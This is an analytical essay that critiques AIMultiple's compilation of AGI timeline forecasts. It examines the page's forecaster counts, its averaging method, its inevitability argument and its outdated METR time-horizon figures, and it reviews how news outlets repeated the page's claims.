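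Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gives the most useful forecast on the list. He puts a 50% chance on "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an agent that can reliably do the range of cognitive tasks an average person can. He expects full AGI, which would match the whole range of human cognition, within roughly a decade. Most of the other entries have neither a probability nor a definition. In his original post, Hinton followed his estimate of 5 to 20 years with the words "but without much confidence". Those words appear in AIMultiple's reference list but not in the entry itself, which now reads that Hinton "found" that AGI could take that long.

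Kurzweil's entry has become less accurate. Listing his singularity date among AGI forecasts makes him look like one of the most cautious forecasters, although his AGI date, 2029, is among the more optimistic. The May 2025 list also included a 2024 forecast of 2032 for him, which AIMultiple has since removed.

Patrick Winston's 2040 date has an even weaker basis, because he was making fun of such dates. He had said that people had been predicting "20 years" for the past 50 years, and that he was fine with it because it would be true eventually. When pressed for a number, he said "with a knife at my throat, I would say 20 years". After the reader's correction in 2021, Dilmegani added that Winston thought the date very hard to estimate, but 2040 is still on the list.

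### How AIMultiple counts 10,000 predictions

The May 2025 total of 8,590 is the sum of 5,288 survey participants, 3,290 Metaculus forecasters and 12 individuals. The survey figure is hard to reproduce, because the participant numbers in that version's entries add up to 5,407. The Metaculus figure is the sum of the 172, 81, 1,563 and 1,474 forecasters on four questions. Anyone who answered all four is counted four times, so the 3,290 may include as few as 1,563 different people. Counting this way is fair for a total of "predictions", since one person can make several, but Dilmegani also described the 8,590 as researchers, scientists and market participants, who should each be counted once.

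The November 2026 total of 10,000 seems to be a rounded sum of more than 6,000 survey participants, 3,900 market predictions and 18 individuals. Dilmegani attributes the 3,900 to Manifold, Kalshi and Metaculus together. But the three current Metaculus questions alone have about 3,880 forecasters, so the 3,900 can't also include Manifold's 1,100, and the total is too low in this respect. The two largest Metaculus questions have 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, many of whom are probably the same people counted twice.

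Dilmegani's count of survey respondents is too high. He writes that more than 6,000 "AI researchers and experts" estimated when AGI might occur, but by AIMultiple's own figures, the surveys that asked about dates, including LEAP's 205 experts, add up to 5,137. The count exceeds 6,000 only if it also includes both the 475 respondents to the AAAI panel, who gave no date, and LEAP's 52 superforecasters and 601 members of the public. With the correct number of replies for Müller and Bostrom, and only the ESPAI participants who answered the HLMI question, the total is about 3,300 at most.

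That is still a lot of people. Adding more would do little to make the date more reliable, because a larger sample reduces only the random differences between groups of respondents. If a question's wording pushes answers in one direction, it does so whether 300 or 3,000 people respond.

### The chart's average

AIMultiple sorts the forecasts into three categories: scientists, individuals and prediction markets. For each year in which people made forecasts, it plots each category's weighted average. AIMultiple doesn't state the weights in the article's text, though the number of participants would be a natural choice.

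As an illustration, suppose AIMultiple weighted the August 2026 forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold in that way. The dates are 2028 from 1,800 people, 2029 from 180, 2033 from 1,900 and 2034 from 1,100:

(2028 × 1,800 + 2029 × 180 + 2033 × 1,900 + 2034 × 1,100) ÷ 4,980 ≈ 2031.3

The average is about 2031, and equal weights would also give 2031. That year falls between the 2028 forecast for an easy test and the 2033 and 2034 forecasts for harder ones, and it is not the forecast for any of the four events.

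Changing the mix of questions can also move the average, even if no forecaster has changed their mind. Without Manifold, the same calculation gives 2030.5, about nine months earlier, so dropping that source would make AGI look closer on the chart. The category for individuals has the same weakness and far fewer forecasts to average, so one misplaced entry such as Kurzweil's can have a large effect. AIMultiple says the chart includes 18 individuals but lists only 14. The other four may include Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, whose forecast appears elsewhere in the article.

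Benjamin Todd's *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025), another compilation of expert forecasts, avoids these problems by treating company leaders, AI researchers and experienced forecasters separately. It considers what each group is likely to know and where it may be biased. Todd also kept the groups separate when he scored recent forecasts in October 2026, which let him see that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic and that researchers had expected slower progress than occurred. An average of the two groups might have looked accurate and hidden both errors. If AIMultiple presented its current sources this way, readers would see 2050 for LEAP's experts, 2033 for Metaculus users and 2026 to 2029 for the heads of the leading AI companies.

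## The claim that AGI is inevitable, and how the press used the page

AIMultiple's page also answers the question of whether AGI will arrive at all, and it does so more confidently than it gives any date. The November 2026 version opens by calling AGI "inevitable according to most AI experts". Further down, Dilmegani gives the reasoning:

1. Human intelligence is fixed unless people merge their minds with machines, and research on brain-computer interfaces is at an early stage.
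2. Machine intelligence depends on algorithms, processing power and data, which are all improving or growing.
3. Nobody has yet come across a hard limit to machine intelligence.
4. It is therefore only a matter of time before machines overtake people.

These premises are not enough to establish the conclusion, because a quantity can grow forever without passing a fixed level. The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, for example, increases with every term but never exceeds 1. The argument therefore also has to assume that machine intelligence won't level off below the human level. The third premise supports this assumption only weakly, because there could be a limit ahead that nobody has reached yet. Governments or companies could also stop the work before it succeeds.

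The growth also has to extend to every human ability, because the page defines AGI as matching human abilities across all tasks. Dilmegani describes a test of ten cognitive abilities on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and concludes that current models are roughly halfway to AGI. But Adam Khoja and Laura Hiscott, whose analysis he summarises, think that learning continuously and storing long-term memories will take at least one more breakthrough. If the ten abilities counted equally, a system with full marks on nine and none for memory would score 90% and still not be AGI.

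The first premise matters less. In 2021 a reader called Michael Hannon objected that drugs, gene therapy or better learning might raise human intelligence too. They might, but machines would still overtake people if machine intelligence improved faster.

### Is the growth continuing?

For processing power, Dilmegani relies on the research group Epoch AI, which found that the computation used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI also judged that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030, despite constraints on electricity, chips, data and the speed of communication between chips. This is good evidence that computation, one input to AI development, can keep growing for several years.

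However, ability does not grow in proportion to computation. Elsewhere on the page, Dilmegani cites a paper that puts the scaling exponent of language models at about 0.1. If errors fall in proportion to computation raised to the power of −0.1, halving them takes 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as much computation. If computation grows four to five times a year, that increase takes between four and five years. Dilmegani uses the paper to question benchmarks but does not apply it to his argument for inevitability.

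Even so, halving the errors could be very valuable. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step wrong 1% of the time finishes the task 37% of the time, and halving the error rate raises that to 61%. Better algorithms can also reduce errors without extra computation. Direct measurements of what models can do are therefore the most useful evidence.

Dilmegani takes his from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

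P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of t at which it has an even chance of succeeding), and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. It usually finishes much faster than a person would.

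AIMultiple's figure for this measure, "nearly an hour" for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, is badly out of date. METR added GPT-5 in August 2025 and puts its horizon at around two hours and 17 minutes, so AIMultiple credits GPT-5.6 with less than half the horizon of an earlier model in the same series.

Later models have much longer time horizons. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which suggests that the best models were near or beyond that length. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using tasks that take people far longer. AIMultiple's doubling time of seven months is also too long. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a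 doubling time of four months in METR's plot before this update. METR's update came eleven days after AIMultiple's, so Dilmegani could not have used it, but the GPT-5 figure had been available for over a year.

The difference shifts the projection by about three years. If models can do one-hour tasks in November 2026 and that length doubles every seven months, they would reach 40-hour tasks, a full working week, in late 2029. If the starting point is GPT-5's two hours and 17 minutes in August 2025 and the length doubles every four months, they would get there around the end of 2026. This mistake makes AIMultiple's argument look weaker than it is.

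The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a measured horizon of 10 hours could then have a true horizon anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

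Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI, either. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the older part of the trend less impressive, but recent growth has come at lengths where each doubling is a real increase in difficulty.

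### Is it growth in the right abilities?

METR's main tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. Most jobs are messier, and METR found that models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. It found similar exponential trends outside software, but expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

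OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set, Newsroom America reports. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares AI companies' internal data with estimates that extend METR's trend. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, he finds that the estimated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

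Judgment is another weak point. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving here too. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

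The strongest reason to expect further growth is that AI now helps to build AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of this effect at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It judged that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and it observed no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration.

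Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, the assessment and the public measurements together make a long plateau in the next few years look unlikely. This supports Dilmegani's argument better than anything on his page, though saying that progress is unlikely to stall soon is a weaker claim than saying that AGI is inevitable.

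### The three objections

Dilmegani lists three arguments "against the importance or existence of AGI" and replies to each.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to retire the term AGI because human intelligence is itself specialised. Each person can do only some of what people in general can do. Dilmegani agrees that intelligence has many dimensions, and adds the example of an amateur who beat a top-level Go program by studying its weaknesses.

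The objection doesn't show that AGI is impossible, since a machine could in principle match people in each dimension. But it weakens the picture of machine intelligence as a single rising line that crosses a fixed human one. Machines passed people at chess long ago and may pass them at other tasks decades apart, so the date of "overtaking" depends on which abilities count.

LeCun also believes, as does the AI researcher Richard Sutton, that making language models larger will not produce human-level intelligence. Both think the field needs new approaches, which could delay AGI without ruling it out.

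**Intelligence does not solve every problem.** Analysing existing data may not be enough for a machine to find a cure for cancer, because new knowledge often requires experiments. Dilmegani replies that a more intelligent system would design better experiments, but he accepts that research has diminishing returns and that some outcomes are too random to predict.

This objection concerns what AGI could achieve, so it has little bearing on whether AGI will exist, but it matters more for the singularity. If experiments take up half the time in a research project, a machine that did all the thinking instantly would only double the project's speed. Rapid self-improvement therefore depends on how much of AI research is spent waiting for experiments, which is why METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic.

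Dilmegani's economic evidence is less convincing. He writes that IQ is not correlated with net worth above about $40,000, using charts from an essay by Nassim Taleb, but a caption describes the same threshold as net income. Leaving out everyone below a threshold also tends to weaken a correlation, even if the underlying relationship is unchanged. And differences between people are weak evidence about a machine that might be well outside the human range and that its owner could copy thousands of times.

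An edit has made this passage worse. In May 2025, Dilmegani wrote that intelligence "is not the only ingredient to economic value generation", which is true. The November 2026 version omits "only", so the sentence now means that intelligence is not an ingredient at all.

Dilmegani uses the Church-Turing thesis to answer the objection that the brain cannot be modelled. He says it shows that a simple machine with unlimited time and memory can model "any computational machine, including the human brain". AIMultiple has corrected the date of the thesis from 1950 to 1936, but his answer has a more serious problem.

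The thesis holds that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with as much memory as it needs, can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following step-by-step rules. Whether everything the brain does is a calculation of this kind is a separate question. By calling the brain a computational machine, Dilmegani assumes the point that the objection disputes. In a later passage, Dilmegani goes further and claims that the thesis "implies that human cognition can be simulated by machines".

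To reach that conclusion, he would need another premise, for example that a computer can simulate any physical process to whatever accuracy is required. If the mind is also the product of a physical brain, then a computer could simulate human cognition. Many scientists find both ideas plausible, but neither follows from the Church-Turing thesis.

Dilmegani also treats the need for infinite time and memory as a problem that brain modelling would somehow have to avoid. A Turing machine has no fixed limit on memory, but any calculation that finishes uses a finite amount. The practical question is whether a machine with that much memory could be built. A reader, Magnus RC Wootton, suggested in 2020 that recreating the brain might be possible in principle but too demanding in practice. Dilmegani replied that most computer scientists working on AI would agree that the brain's capabilities can be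 replicated.

A better reply is that AGI doesn't require a model of the brain. The page defines AGI by what a system can do, and programs already play Go and prove theorems without copying how people do it. The objection would succeed only if some human ability depended on a process that no computer could reproduce or replace.

### Do most experts think AGI is inevitable?

The surveys on the page don't establish that AGI is inevitable. Someone who sees a 50% chance of AGI by 2047 could put the chance of it ever arriving at 60% or 99%. The medians from LEAP and from Müller and Bostrom aren't evidence of inevitability either, because both set aside the possibility that AGI never arrives.

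The 2019 survey of 32 researchers is more relevant, because respondents could answer "never". About four in five gave a date instead, which suggests that most of this small group expected the singularity eventually. But people can expect something and still have serious doubts, and nobody asked them whether they thought it was inevitable. A reasonable summary would be that most surveyed experts expect AGI eventually.

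### News coverage and citations

Journalists repeated the stronger version of the claim. In 2025, Live Science reported that AGI was "a matter of when, not if" and that the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers suggested it would arrive "by 2040 at the latest". The year was AIMultiple's mistake, and its wording probably contributed to "at the latest". In the May 2025 version of the page, HLMI was "estimated to occur until 2040", with no mention of a 50% chance, and a journalist could easily read "until" as a deadline.

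Live Science also introduced errors of its own. It reported a 50% probability of human-level AI "at some point between 2040 and 2061", but those were the earliest and latest years by which different surveys gave a 50% chance, so 50% was not the chance of AGI arriving within that period. It also turned Dilmegani's remark that nobody had yet met a limit to machine intelligence into the claim that computing power has no theoretical limit, "according to Moore's Law". Moore's law is an observation about how often the number of transistors on a chip doubles, and Dilmegani reports that most experts expect it to end this decade. The article did include LeCun's objections and doubts about whether Moore's law still holds.

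ZME Science was more careful with the same version of the page. It kept the 50% probability and warned that technology leaders can gain from exaggerating progress, but it repeated the incorrect 2040 date. Its claim that many researchers had thought AGI "a century away" a decade earlier doesn't fit the surveys, in which the years given for a 50% chance of AGI were 2040 in 2012–13 and 2061 in 2016.

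Popular Mechanics chose the most extreme forecast for its headline, which put the singularity within six months. A copy from January 2026 has three months instead, possibly just because time had passed. The near date came from one company head, Dario Amodei, whose forecast at the time was 2026, while the surveys on the page pointed to the 2040s or later. Both deadlines had passed by November 2026, when Dilmegani still wrote that AI lacked the general flexibility of human intelligence.

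Live Science's later coverage was much better. Its 2026 article *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* refers to a "2025 study" of over 8,000 predictions, almost certainly AIMultiple's, but reports only that some people see a roughly 50% chance of human-level AGI within a few decades. It also quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who points out that an exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from any point on it. Feeling that we are at a turning point is therefore poor evidence that we are.

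AIMultiple lists more prominent organisations that have cited Dilmegani, including the *Washington Post*, Forbes, Deloitte, the World Economic Forum and the European Commission. But the list covers all his work at AIMultiple, which includes many articles on business software, and it does not show whether any of these organisations cited the forecast page.
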